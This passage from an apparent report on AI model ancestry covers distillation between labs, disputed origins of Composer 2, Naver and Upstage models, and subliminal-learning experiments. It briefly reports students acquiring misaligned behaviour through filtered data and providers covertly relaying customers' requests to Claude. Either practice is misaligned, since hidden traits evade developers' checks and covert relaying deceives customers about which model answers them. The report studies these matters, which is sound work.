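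Each of the three learned from DeepSeek-R1 and at least one of Alibaba's models. SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 are linked partly through OpenThoughts3, a public collection of 1.2 million questions with answers by QwQ-32B. Hugging Face trained SmolLM3 on this collection, and Ai2 used a version of it for Olmo 3's reasoning model. The collection is much stronger evidence of a shared teacher than the TheoremQA questions that also turned up in both models' training, because QwQ-32B wrote its answers. Both models also trained on web pages from FineMath.

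SmolLM3 has a less obvious link to OpenAI. To train it to prefer good answers when it isn't writing out its reasoning, Hugging Face used a set of answers that Ai2 had GPT-4o rank for an earlier project, Tülu 3. Hugging Face's account mentions Tülu, but a reader would have to look up Ai2's paper to learn that GPT-4o did the ranking.

These three models are among the best documented, so they don't establish what other developers do. Licensing also helps explain why open models appear so often in such lists. DeepSeek released R1 under a licence that explicitly allows distillation, while OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their outputs to train competing models. Developers can therefore say freely that they trained on R1's outputs, but have reason to keep quiet if they broke a chatbot's terms of service. As a result, commercial models are likely to be underrepresented among the teachers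 in published recipes.

### What Chinese papers and patents declare

Chinese researchers have been more open about using American commercial models. Reuters' *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (July 2026) reported on more than 80 academic papers and patents. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, had analysed over 60 of the papers. Reuters verified the academic literature and identified about two dozen more military-linked cases. Reuters' November investigation covered more than 300 documents, including research, company disclosures, job advertisements and government papers. The two reviews and Cheung's own article name the following teachers.

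| Teacher | Who used it | What for |
|---|---|---|
| o1 and GPT-4o mini | Shanghai Jiao Tong University | Answers and translations for further training of Qwen2.5-72B |
| GPT-4 and GPT-4o | Alibaba | Training material in languages other than Chinese, for smaller Qwen models |
| GPT-4o | Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the delivery company Meituan | Plans for coordinating several AI agents on programming problems |
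| GPT-3.5 | A military intelligence and cyber-warfare unit in Beijing | Summaries of software code |
| InstructGPT | Xidian University and a counterterrorism laboratory | Reasoned answers to questions |
| Claude 3 Haiku | North University of China | Training text for a classifier intended for social media monitoring |

OpenAI's models are the teachers in five of the six projects. The students learned quite narrow skills. The military unit didn't want to send classified code to an outside company, so it had GPT-3.5 summarise other code and trained a domestic model on the summaries to run inside military networks. *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026) quotes the unit's conclusion that the domestic model's summaries did not differ significantly from GPT-3.5's in accuracy, completeness or concision. The student may well share GPT-3.5's errors in describing code,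 but that is no reason to expect the two models to agree about history or medicine.

Of these projects, Alibaba's could have the widest consequences, because so many developers build on Qwen. In an April 2025 paper, Alibaba researchers described having GPT-4 and GPT-4o write material, then refining and scoring it before using it to train smaller Qwen models. If Alibaba also trained its released models on this material, thousands of products built on Qwen would have OpenAI's models among their ancestors. Reuters doesn't report that it did, and the paper doesn't settle the question, since companies often publish experiments that never reach their products.

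The reviews have further limits as evidence about commercial models. Both are based on searches for distillation, so they can show that the practice is widespread but not what proportion of Chinese models came from it. Neither reports how many of its documents name an American teacher. Some of the documents describe other kinds of distillation, such as shrinking an image-processing model to run on a drone. Cheung also notes that Chinese journals take one to two years to publish, so the papers mostly describe teachers from 2023 and 2024. He considers them a minimum, since developers have legal and political reasons to conceal distillation. That is a fair reason to expect an undercount, but the papers can't show how large it is.

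The references in Cheung's article seem to be mixed up. The note for the classifier trained with Claude cites a paper on attacks against military command systems, while a note for a different claim cites a paper on text classification. The case itself seems sound, because Reuters independently describes the same classifier and names the specific Claude model.

### Chatbot text on the web

A developer can also train on a chatbot's output by accident. People publish chatbot answers on forums, blogs and shopping sites, Common Crawl saves the pages, and developers pretrain on them. In the expanded version of its R1 paper, DeepSeek stated that it hadn't deliberately used synthetic data in the final stage of pretraining V3-Base, the model from which it made R1. However, it had found that some web pages in the training data contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, and it said V3-Base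 might have acquired knowledge from them indirectly. Outsiders can't check how many such pages there were. If the influence was substantial, it could have reached R1's six students and, through R1's traces, the three American models.

*More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans* (2025), a study by the search-marketing firm Graphite, measured how common AI-generated articles are. Graphite ran a random sample of 65,000 English-language articles from Common Crawl, published between January 2020 and May 2025, through a commercial detector from Surfer. It counted an article as AI-generated if the detector attributed more than half of the text to a model. By November 2024, AI-generated articles slightly outnumbered those written by people, and their share then levelled off.

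In Graphite's tests, the detector wrongly flagged 4.2% of articles from before ChatGPT's release, which people had almost certainly written, and missed 0.6% of articles that Graphite had generated with GPT-4o. If t is the true AI-generated share, the detector will flag 0.994t + 0.042(1 − t) of all articles. Setting this equal to 50% gives t of about 48%, so correcting for the measured errors barely changes the result. The larger uncertainty is whether the 0.6% miss rate applies to other models, or to articles that a person edited after a chatbot wrote them. If the detector misses more of those, the true share is higher.

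Estimates also depend on what counts as AI-written. Ahrefs, another search-marketing firm, examined 900,000 new web pages from April 2025 and found some AI-generated text on 74.2% of them, but classified only 2.5% as entirely AI-generated. The share is much smaller on Wikipedia, where volunteer editors remove poor articles. *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff, 2024) used detectors set to flag only 1% of articles from before the release of GPT-3.5. These detectors flagged over 5% of the English articles created in August 2024, or about 4% after subtracting the expected false positives.

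These figures don't measure the share of AI-written text in a training corpus. Many of the 96 crawls in FineWeb are older than ChatGPT, so the full dataset contains a much smaller share of chatbot text than a sample of new articles does. Filters might remove some of that text, but those that look for short pages or unfinished sentences probably won't, because chatbots write long pages in complete sentences. The share will tend to rise as developers add newer crawls.

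Detectors estimate whether a model wrote a page, but the three studies don't identify which model. OpenAI's models probably wrote much of this text, since ChatGPT is so popular. Two developers who add the same recent crawl will both train on the same model-written pages, and neither could name the teacher even if it wanted to publish a complete recipe.

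## Cases in which a model's origin was undisclosed or disputed

The developers of SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 chose to name their models' teachers. The origins of some other models became public only because users, rivals or contest judges discovered them, and some developers deny allegations about where their models came from. The evidence ranges from a company's admission to claims by anonymous sources.

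### Composer 2 and its Chinese base model

On 19 March 2026 Cursor, which sells a code editor with built-in AI, released a programming model called Composer 2 and presented it as its own. In its launch post, Cursor credited the improvement over the previous version to "continued pretraining", which means further pretraining of an existing model, but didn't name that model. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that users then spotted references to Kimi, a family of models from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) instead credits the discovery to Kimi employees who had examined the model.

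By 21 March Cursor had confirmed that Composer 2 started from Kimi K2.5. Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, said that only about a quarter of the compute behind the final model came from the base, and the rest from Cursor's own training. The Decoder reports his figure as a quarter of the pretraining, a narrower claim. Moonshot backed Cursor's account and said the use was authorised under a commercial partnership through Fireworks AI, a model-hosting company. Aman Sanger, a co-founder of Cursor, called the omission "a miss" and promised to correct it for the next model. The Decoder suspects that Cursor didn't want to concede that it can't build a leading base model itself.

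Robinson's compute figure is a poor guide to how closely the two models are related. If Cursor used three times as much compute as Moonshot, it still used all of it to adjust weights that Moonshot had already trained. Sanger had told Bloomberg that Composer 2 was trained exclusively on code, but that can only describe Cursor's training, because Kimi K2.5 is a general-purpose model. If Composer 2 writes an invoicing program and gets a tax rule wrong, the mistake may well come from Moonshot's pretraining, so Kimi K2.5 would be a doubtful choice to review the program. The correlation between the two models' errors can't be calculated from the compute figure and would have to be measured.

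Cursor apparently broke no licence. Moonshot had agreed to the use, and Cursor's customers still didn't know about it.

### Naver and South Korea's independence test

South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT runs a contest to develop national AI models that don't depend on foreign technology. Five teams, led by Naver Cloud, NC AI, SK Telecom, LG AI Research and the start-up Upstage, presented their models at the end of December 2025. Within about a week, outsiders had accused two of the teams of using Chinese models.

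Naver's HyperCLOVA X SEED 32B Think contained weights from Alibaba's Qwen in its vision encoder, the component that converts images and video into signals the language model can process. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Controversy Over 'From Scratch' Standards for Proprietary AI Models*, critics pointed to a high cosine similarity between the two encoders' weights. Cosine similarity measures how close two lists of numbers are to being proportional.

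Naver acknowledged using the encoder, calling this a technical decision to adopt a proven, standard component, and said it could later substitute its own vision technology. It also compared the encoder to an optic nerve and the rest of the model to the brain. Critics answered that the encoder makes up about 12% of the model's weights and helps determine which parts of an image matter.

The rules were vague at that point. The call for proposals required a model developed domestically from design to pretraining, with no licensing problems over other companies' models. In early January a ministry official said there was no global standard for building a model "from scratch".

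On 15 January the ministry disqualified Naver, explaining that a team that uses an open model must reset the weights completely, retrain them on data it has secured itself, and be able to prove that it did so. The finished model must also be free of outside licensing constraints, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race*. Naver had left Alibaba's encoder weights unchanged. It would have advanced on its score alone, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver's Unexpected Exit in First Evaluation* (2026). Naver argued that it had its own encoder and had made minimal use of Qwen's, but the ministry disregarded this because the explanation arrived after the evaluation had begun. Naver accepted the decision and did not seek to rejoin.

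The criterion is clearer about weights than about teacher models. A team that started from random weights and trained on answers it had collected from GPT-4o would pass the first half of the test, but it is debatable whether that team "secured" the data itself.

A borrowed component affects only the checks that use it. Suppose the law firm's reporter, Heron, and its verifier, Tern, both used Qwen's vision encoder to read scanned contracts. If the encoder misread a smudged "60 days" as "30 days", both language models would receive the wrong figure, even if their developers had trained them independently. The shared encoder would make no difference on typed text.

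### Upstage and its training logs

A more serious accusation, against Upstage, turned out to be wrong. Ko Suk-hyun, the head of the Korean company Sionic AI, suggested that Upstage had fine-tuned its Solar Open 100B from GLM-4.5-Air, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu. KoreaTechDesk reports that he relied on a cosine similarity of 96.8% between the two models' layer-normalisation weights, a small group of weights that rescale the signals passing through a model.

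A figure of 96.8% is weak evidence for these weights, because they usually start at the same value in every model and tend to stay positive, so almost any two sets are roughly in proportion. For example, the sets 1.0, 1.2, 0.8 and 1.2, 0.9, 0.9 have a cosine similarity of about 98%, but their Pearson correlation, which measures whether the numbers rise and fall together, is zero. Kim Sung-hoon, Upstage's chief executive, compared Ko's method to accusing one English dictionary of copying another because both contain the same alphabet.

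At a public session in Seoul on 2 January, Kim also showed training logs and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. The logs began with the high prediction error expected of random weights, and the model's test scores rose steadily over three months of training. A model that started from GLM's weights would have done well from the beginning. He said that only 0.0004% of Solar's weights matched GLM's. That figure is weaker evidence, because fine-tuning changes most weights slightly and so leaves few exact matches even between closely related models.

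Ko's side apologised for errors in its statistics, and Upstage advanced to the second round. Evaluators still criticised Upstage for failing to credit open-source models and made a similar criticism of SK Telecom. The logs settled where the weights came from, but they couldn't have ruled out training on GLM's answers, since a model that learns from a teacher can also start from random weights.

### Anthropic's two disclosures

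Disputes about distillation are harder to settle, because the student has no copied weights to compare with the teacher's. The best evidence is usually the teacher company's record of who sent requests to its model, and outsiders can't inspect that record.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of sending Claude more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) extended the accusation to seven companies.

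| Company and its models | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (Qwen) | Not accused | Over 151 million | May to July 2026 |
| Moonshot (Kimi) | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million | May to July 2026 |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu, or Z.ai (GLM) | Not accused | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
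| Xiaomi (MiMo) | Not accused | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count | |
| SenseTime | Not accused | No count | |

Anthropic says it attributed the campaigns with high confidence. For the February cases it cites network addresses, account data and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same activity. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers and matched data from the Moonshot accounts to the public profiles of senior staff. It confirmed the timing of MiniMax's campaign against the company's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during that campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. The evidence on SenseTime is different because Anthropic says the company bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors.

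The exchange counts are hard to compare. DeepSeek's averages about 860,000 a day and Moonshot's about 250,000, although Moonshot's total is larger. An exchange also isn't the same as a training example. Anthropic says it traced more than three million exchanges over ten days to Zhipu, and that Zhipu used most of them to clean up material it had already collected. It says Alibaba also used Claude to help build its training software. But even if only 1% of Alibaba's exchanges became training examples, that would be 1.5 million, nearly twice as many as DeepSeek used to train R1's six student models.

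The Alibaba accusation could matter most to buyers. Anthropic says the transcripts helped train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, and Qwen has more declared descendants than any other family of language models. If Anthropic is right, a legal assistant fine-tuned from Qwen 3.6 descends partly from Claude, and its vendor could accurately list the base model and its own data without knowing this. A law firm that used Claude to check the assistant's work would be using one of the assistant's ancestors.

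A student doesn't necessarily take on its teacher's usual opinions. In February Anthropic said that DeepSeek had Claude write "censorship-safe" alternatives to politically sensitive questions, such as those about dissidents and Communist Party leaders, probably to train its own models to steer conversations away from these topics. A model trained on that material could learn to avoid subjects that Claude would discuss. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria.

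### The American agencies' advisory

The widest accusations came on 8 September 2026 from three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, they accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy rather than a supplement to it.

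Unlike Anthropic's disclosures, the advisory lists teachers from several American companies. The agencies accuse DeepSeek and Moonshot of using Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models. They say Alibaba and StepFun used Claude and GPT, and MiniMax used Claude and Gemini. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) names GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 as Z.AI's teachers. Claude is therefore listed for all six companies. If the agencies are right, a buyer who used one of these companies' models to check another's could be relying on two models with the same teacher, even though neither developer is American or has a stake in the other.

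The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled twelve models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, after that period ended. GPT-5 can't have trained the original R1, which DeepSeek released in January 2025. Among the twelve, only GPT-4 and GPT-4o were clearly available before then. The agencies may mean later versions of R1 and V3, since DeepSeek updated both during 2025, but the list isn't a reliable record of R1's ancestry. Uncertainty about that ancestry extends to the models that Hugging Face, Ai2 and Nvidia trained on R1's reasoning traces.

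The agencies say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic's September report, however, mentions only one distillation case involving a model of Fable's class, and the attempt on Fable that it describes was by Zhipu. The agencies may have had other information, but they don't explain the difference.

American companies have also done this to one another. According to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*, OpenAI has pointed out that Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that his company xAI had used OpenAI's outputs to train its models. An admission in court is better evidence than an unpublished log. If xAI trained Grok 4 this way, and DeepSeek did learn from Grok 4, some of OpenAI's influence would have reached DeepSeek through xAI.

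### OpenAI, Moonshot and GPT-6 Astra

On 30 September OpenAI published its own, more limited accusation. *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an attempt to extract hidden reasoning traces from OpenAI's models and calls the activity "consistent with adversarial distillation". OpenAI linked people associated with Moonshot to the core of the campaign. It said that nobody had broken its encryption or gained direct access to stored conversations.

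OpenAI's figures are small compared with Anthropic's. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users, with the heaviest traffic on 24 and 25 July. OpenAI said the attempts were "not necessarily successful", gave no success rate, and wasn't sure that all the operators were connected. A small collection can still be useful for training. The Shanghai researchers who fine-tuned Qwen on o1's answers used only 10,750 examples. But OpenAI's statement doesn't establish that any of the material was used to train a Kimi model.

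In October, The Information's *OpenAI's Astra Model Becomes Top Distillation Target for China's AI Labs* reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most powerful released model. NDTV's *DeepSeek, Moonshot Used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra To Train Latest Models* named the models reportedly trained with Astra as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash 1017, and attributed the report to people with direct knowledge of the matter. OpenAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot did not immediately respond to Reuters.

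DeepSeek launched its model on 17 October, about six weeks after OpenAI began releasing Astra. If the report of copying is accurate, a new teacher can influence a competitor's product within weeks. Anthropic said in October that new safeguards had cut the data available to distillers by 90% to 99%, and sources cited in IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* said that such restrictions had pushed the Chinese companies towards OpenAI. Two versions of Kimi with nearly identical names could therefore have different main teachers, so a buyer who had investigated K3's ancestry would have to investigate K3.1 Pro separately.

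IBTimes UK also notes that nobody has independently published server logs, account records or training data that would establish the alleged campaigns. Similar answers from two models don't prove that one learned from the other, since both may have learned from the same web pages.

### What the accused companies and China reply

Moonshot made the most specific denial, saying in July that it had not created Kimi K3 by distillation. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said at the time that it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models. The denial came before the accusations of September and October, so it doesn't address them in detail.

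The Chinese government has rejected the accusations in general terms. After a White House memorandum in April alleged industrial-scale distillation, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson called the claims groundless and a deliberate attack on China's AI industry. The Ministry of Commerce answered the agencies' advisory on 9 September. It said the accusations lacked factual and legal grounds and that distillation was a widely used, neutral technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. The second point is true, but it has no bearing on whether these companies trained on American models.

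Anthropic had already accused Alibaba in a letter that Reuters saw in June. Alibaba didn't respond to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The newspaper's article, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), quoted Tian Feng, who formerly ran a research institute at SenseTime. Tian said that Chinese companies had advanced through lawful data and better algorithms, and that the accusations were meant to hold China back. Anthropic accused SenseTime itself three months later.

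Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Anthropic competes with these companies and used its February disclosure to argue for export controls on advanced chips. It had announced no lawsuits against the three companies when *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) described the sceptical reaction. Critics pointed out that Anthropic had paid $1.5 billion to settle authors' claims over its own training data. The settlement is a fair reason to doubt Anthropic's standing to complain, but it has no bearing on whether the requests came from Moonshot or Alibaba.

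Anthropic's claims are more credible than bare accusations because they include dates, numbers and named models, and because OpenAI and the American agencies also accuse Moonshot. But the three accounts may not be fully independent. Anthropic says it shares information about distillation with other AI companies and the authorities, and the agencies don't disclose how much of their evidence came from the companies.

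### Requests answered by another company's model

Besides distillation, Anthropic's September report accuses Moonshot and DeepSeek of forwarding some customers' requests to Claude and returning Claude's answers as if their own models had written them. Anthropic says Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 customer requests in one ten-day period, most of them to Claude Opus, and saved at least some of the exchanges to train its own models.

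According to Anthropic, DeepSeek selected requests from people using its models through certain coding tools, including Anthropic's Claude Code, and relayed some of those requests to Claude Opus. Xiaomi also replayed its customers' conversations through Claude, but Anthropic found no sign that it used Claude's answers to serve those customers.

Anthropic's evidence includes the content of the requests. One came from an engineer building an internal system for a large Chinese state-owned enterprise, who believed he was using Kimi and disclosed working passwords and code. Anthropic would have had little other reason to receive such material, so it is plausible that requests to Kimi were relayed to Claude. However, this is one company's account of its competitors. Anthropic also doesn't give the total number of requests that Moonshot or DeepSeek handled, so the share that went to Claude is unknown.

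For someone buying a verifier, this is worse than a shared teacher, because the reporter and the verifier may be the same model. Suppose a company writes code with Claude Opus and pays for Kimi to review it. At the 10% error rates and 0.39 correlation of the earlier example, the verifier would catch about 55% of the reporter's errors. Now suppose the provider sends 30% of the reviews to Claude Opus instead. In the extreme case, where Claude misses every error it made the first time, the share of errors caught falls to 0.7 × 55%, or about 38%. In practice Claude would catch some of its own mistakes on a second reading, so the loss would be smaller.

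Testing the verifier beforehand might not reveal the problem. If relaying requests to Claude depended on the coding tool a customer used, as Anthropic says it did at DeepSeek, a buyer who tried the model on DeepSeek's website might get answers from DeepSeek's model, then get Claude's once staff connected it to their coding software. The published description of the model could be accurate and still not describe the model that answered a request.

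### How such cases come to light

The Composer 2 case shows that a company can sell a model without telling its customers which model it started from. If the accusers in the distillation cases are right, some developers also conceal which teacher models they used. These cases don't show how often this happens, because only those that somebody exposed are known.

Each exposure also depended on unusual circumstances. Users or Moonshot's own staff recognised Kimi in Composer 2, and outsiders could compare Naver's weights with Qwen's. Anthropic and OpenAI could examine requests that had passed through their own systems, and Musk made his admission during a lawsuit he had brought. A company that removed the original name and kept the weights on its own servers could avoid exposure in all of these ways.

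The known cases also depend on where people look. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so it has a particular reason to investigate traffic from Chinese companies. The long list of Chinese names therefore doesn't show that companies elsewhere distil less. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*, the disclosures don't measure how common distillation is even within China. A buyer who finds no accusation against a verifier has learned very little about its ancestry. Counting accusations can also produce false positives, since the count would have included Upstage.

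## Experiments on what a student model takes over from its teacher

Even if every distillation accusation is true, the public record doesn't show what the students acquired from their teachers. Researchers can study this by making both the teacher and the student themselves, so they know the exact ancestry. Since 2025, such experiments have shown that a student can acquire a teacher's preferences from text with no visible connection to them, such as lists of numbers. The effect is strong when the two models start from the same weights and usually weak when they don't.

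### The basic design

Alex Cloud and colleagues first reported the effect, which they called subliminal learning, in a July 2025 preprint that *Nature* published in April 2026. Later studies have mostly kept their design, which *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) describes in four steps. The experimenters give a teacher model a trait, collect its responses to unrelated requests, fine-tune a student on those requests and responses, and ask the student questions about the trait.

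The version in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) is typical. The experimenters use a system prompt, an instruction that comes before every request, to tell the teacher that it loves owls and thinks about them all the time. They then show it a few random numbers and ask for ten more. They discard any reply that contains something other than numbers, so the word "owl" can't reach the student. The student starts from the same base model as the teacher but never receives the system prompt. After training on the teacher's lists, it names the owl as its favourite animal more often than before.

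The experiment needs a control because almost any fine-tuning changes a model's answers a little. The usual control is another student trained the same way on numbers generated by the unmodified base model. If only the student of the teacher that favours owls starts to favour them too, the cause must be in that teacher's numbers.

Animals are convenient because one-word answers are easy to count, but the method has also worked with more serious traits. Hu and colleagues cite experiments in which students acquired a teacher's sentiment towards political figures, and others in which they acquired misaligned behaviour, which is behaviour a developer would want to prevent. This matters to a verifier because a student could still take over something from its teacher after a developer had removed every visible mistake from the synthetic dataset.

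### Whether teacher and student need the same base model

Cloud and colleagues found that transfer through numbers largely disappeared when the teacher and student had different base models. They also argued mathematically that, under certain conditions, a student that starts with the same weights as its teacher moves toward the teacher when trained on its outputs, whatever the outputs are about. These results suggested that transfer requires a shared starting point, and Amjith and colleagues still state this as a requirement, but the mathematical argument shows only that a shared starting point can be enough.

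If hidden transfer required a shared base model, a buyer who had confirmed that the verifier and reporter had separate weights could ignore it.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested the "same model" requirement by separating the ways in which two pretrained models can differ. They can differ in their initial weights (the random numbers from which pretraining starts), the order in which they process the corpus, the corpus itself, size, and architecture (how their processing units are arranged). The team used Pythia, a family of research models trained on the Pile, mostly in a version with 160 million weights, and OLMo models with a billion weights, trained on three different corpora.

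These are base models, which continue text instead of answering questions, so Tang and colleagues adapted the design. They fine-tuned each teacher on 50 sentence openings, such as "My favorite animal is the", each completed with the chosen animal. The teacher then continued lists of random numbers. A filter kept only well-formed lists of up to ten whole numbers between 0 and 999, and each student trained on 10,000 of them. They then gave the student 50 new openings and recorded the probability it assigned to the animal as the next word. A student's gain is that probability minus the control student's, in percentage points.

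For most pairs of models, the team tried ten ways of training the teacher and 30 to 56 ways of training the student. A student counted as a success only if it gave the animal a higher probability than every control student for the same pair of models and the same animal.

| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median gain of those students (points) | Largest gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
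| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 | 98.9 |
| Pythia, same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Pythia, different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 | 29.2 |
| Pythia, different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 | 50.2 |
| OLMo, same initial weights, different corpus | 37% | 2.1 | 13.5 |
| OLMo, different initial weights, same corpus | 48% | 3.4 | 14.1 |
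| OLMo, different initial weights and corpus | 37% | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 | 44.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo, in either direction | 14% | 2.5 | 18.9 |

Some transfer occurred under every condition, which contradicts the claim that a shared base model is necessary. The 19% for Pythia models with different initial weights and data order is 5,010 of 26,879 students. To see how many students would beat every control by chance, the team repeatedly shuffled the labels marking which runs were controls. In 95% of the shuffles, no more than 586 students did. The other conditions passed the same test.

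Transfer was also much stronger when teacher and student shared a base model, as the table shows. Roughly half of the same-model Pythia students gained 35 points or more. Among students with different initial weights and data order, fewer than one in ten beat every control and gained at least 0.8 points. The median gains exclude students that failed, so they overstate the typical student's gain. When the team averaged the dog-preference results over all students, including those that failed, same-model students gained about 45 points more than those with different initial weights and data order.

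This also helps explain why earlier experiments found so little. Tang and colleagues found the successes only by trying hundreds of combinations, so an experimenter who tried a few training settings on two unrelated models would probably have seen nothing. The results also depended on the animal. Among successful students with different initial weights and data order, the median gain was 5.6 points for dogs and 0.4 for pigs.

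### Which shared properties mattered

Among the Pythia models, students that shared the teacher's initial weights but not its data order clearly gained more than students that shared only the data order. Sharing only the data order gave no clear advantage over sharing neither. Among the OLMo models, neither shared initial weights nor a shared corpus made a detectable difference unless the teacher and student were the same model. Only three OLMo pairs shared a corpus but not initial weights, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

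Companies that pretrain their own models start from different random weights, so the table rows with different initial weights match their situation most closely. Two companies' models can still learn the same mistakes from the visible content of Common Crawl pages, but these experiments give little reason to think that learning from the same pages also makes one model much more receptive to hidden signals from the other.

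Tang and colleagues had to retrain some models because the public record of their ancestry was wrong. Researchers had released three Pythia variants that supposedly started from different initial weights than the original. Copies saved early in pretraining showed that the variants' weights exactly matched the original's after one step, apparently because something had reset them. The evidence was still present in the finished models, in rows of weights that training text never affects and that had only shrunk in proportion. Some of the documented data orders were also wrong. If open research models can have wrong records for this long, a buyer shouldn't assume that a commercial vendor's records are right, and vendors rarely publish the early copies needed for the same check.

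Reversing the roles of two models often changed the result. One retrained copy of Pythia passed the dog preference strongly to two near-identical models but acquired little from either. To study this, the team made teachers and students from copies of a model saved at different stages of its pretraining. Transfer in these experiments approximately followed a simple product:

transfer from teacher t to student s ≈ aₜ × bₛ

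Here aₜ measures how effectively the teacher passes on a preference, and bₛ measures how readily the student acquires one. If one copy has a = 0.8 and b = 0.2, and another has a = 0.5 and b = 0.6, transfer is 0.48 from the first copy to the second and 0.10 in the other direction. With a small correction for copies saved close together, this formula accounted for 95% to 98% of the variation in the 13 sets of Pythia results. It fitted one of the four OLMo models much worse.

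A teacher that barely affects copies of its own base model may therefore still affect a more receptive student with a different base model. However, in 70 of 72 comparisons where several Pythia students trained on the same teachers' numbers, the student that shared the teacher's base model stayed ahead throughout training.

### Why a filter misses the signal

The filtered lists never mention an animal, so Tang and colleagues looked for what in them transmitted the preference. They counted how often each number came first in the lists from a biased teacher. Then they took lists from the unmodified model and replaced every number with one drawn at random according to those frequencies. This removed any pattern in the order of the numbers, but the Pythia students still acquired 40% to 92% as much of the preference as they did from the teacher's real lists. The OLMo students acquired only 5%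 to 36% as much.

Which numbers were more frequent also mattered. When the team assigned the same frequencies to different numbers, transfer fell almost to the level of the controls in five of six tests. So a biased teacher may write some numbers slightly more often than an unbiased one would, and a student can acquire the bias from thousands of these small differences, which can't be seen in a single list. In earlier studies of larger chat models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano, shuffling numbers between lists removed most of the effect, so the signal in those models probably depends more on the order of the numbers.

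Researchers still disagree about why related models pick up such signals much more easily. A signal may be present in the data even when a student shows little or no effect. Hu and colleagues wrote a program that searches for the instruction that best explains a dataset. Given number lists from teachers with a favourite animal, it produced an instruction naming the right animal in 18 of 20 attempts. It sometimes recovered the trait from data that had not changed a student. When the team altered the training, for example by adding meaningless tokens to the student's system prompt, some students that had shown no effect acquired the preference.

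### Learning from answers and learning from probabilities

All the results so far come from hard-label distillation, in which the student trains on text the teacher has written. In soft-label distillation, the original form of the technique, the student trains on the teacher's probabilities. Suppose a teacher would write 482 as the next number 3% of the time and an unbiased model 2% of the time. A student that sees only written lists would need roughly a thousand examples to distinguish the two, because each list shows a single choice. With soft labels, the student receives the 3% directly, along with the probabilities of all the other tokens.

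Tang and colleagues used a form called on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and the teacher supplies only the probabilities. First they fine-tuned a teacher on about 8,000 invented documents that mentioned in passing how fond people are of bears. The student then received the opening 64 tokens of ordinary documents from the Pile and continued them. The team excluded any continuation that mentioned an animal. At each position in the remaining text, it calculated the difference between the two models' predictions:

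difference = sum over all tokens v of S(v) × log(S(v) / T(v))

S(v) is the student's probability for token v, and T(v) is the teacher's. The difference is zero when the two are equal for every token. If there are only two possible words, and the teacher gives "bear" 40% and "dog" 60% while the student gives them 10% and 90%, the difference is about 0.23. If training moves the student to 30% and 70%, the difference falls to about 0.02. Training repeatedly adjusts the student's weights to reduce this difference.

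Every student in the comparisons of initial weights and data order gave the chosen animal a higher probability than its control did. Students with the same base model as their teacher did not consistently show a larger effect. The team also paired different models of various sizes and families, including Qwen2.5 with Qwen3, and the student clearly picked up the teacher's preference for bears in 26 of 30 pairs. In 13 of the 30, the student acquired more of the preference from the unrelated teacher than from one with its own base model. The four failures all involved Pythia-160M learning from much larger Pythia models.

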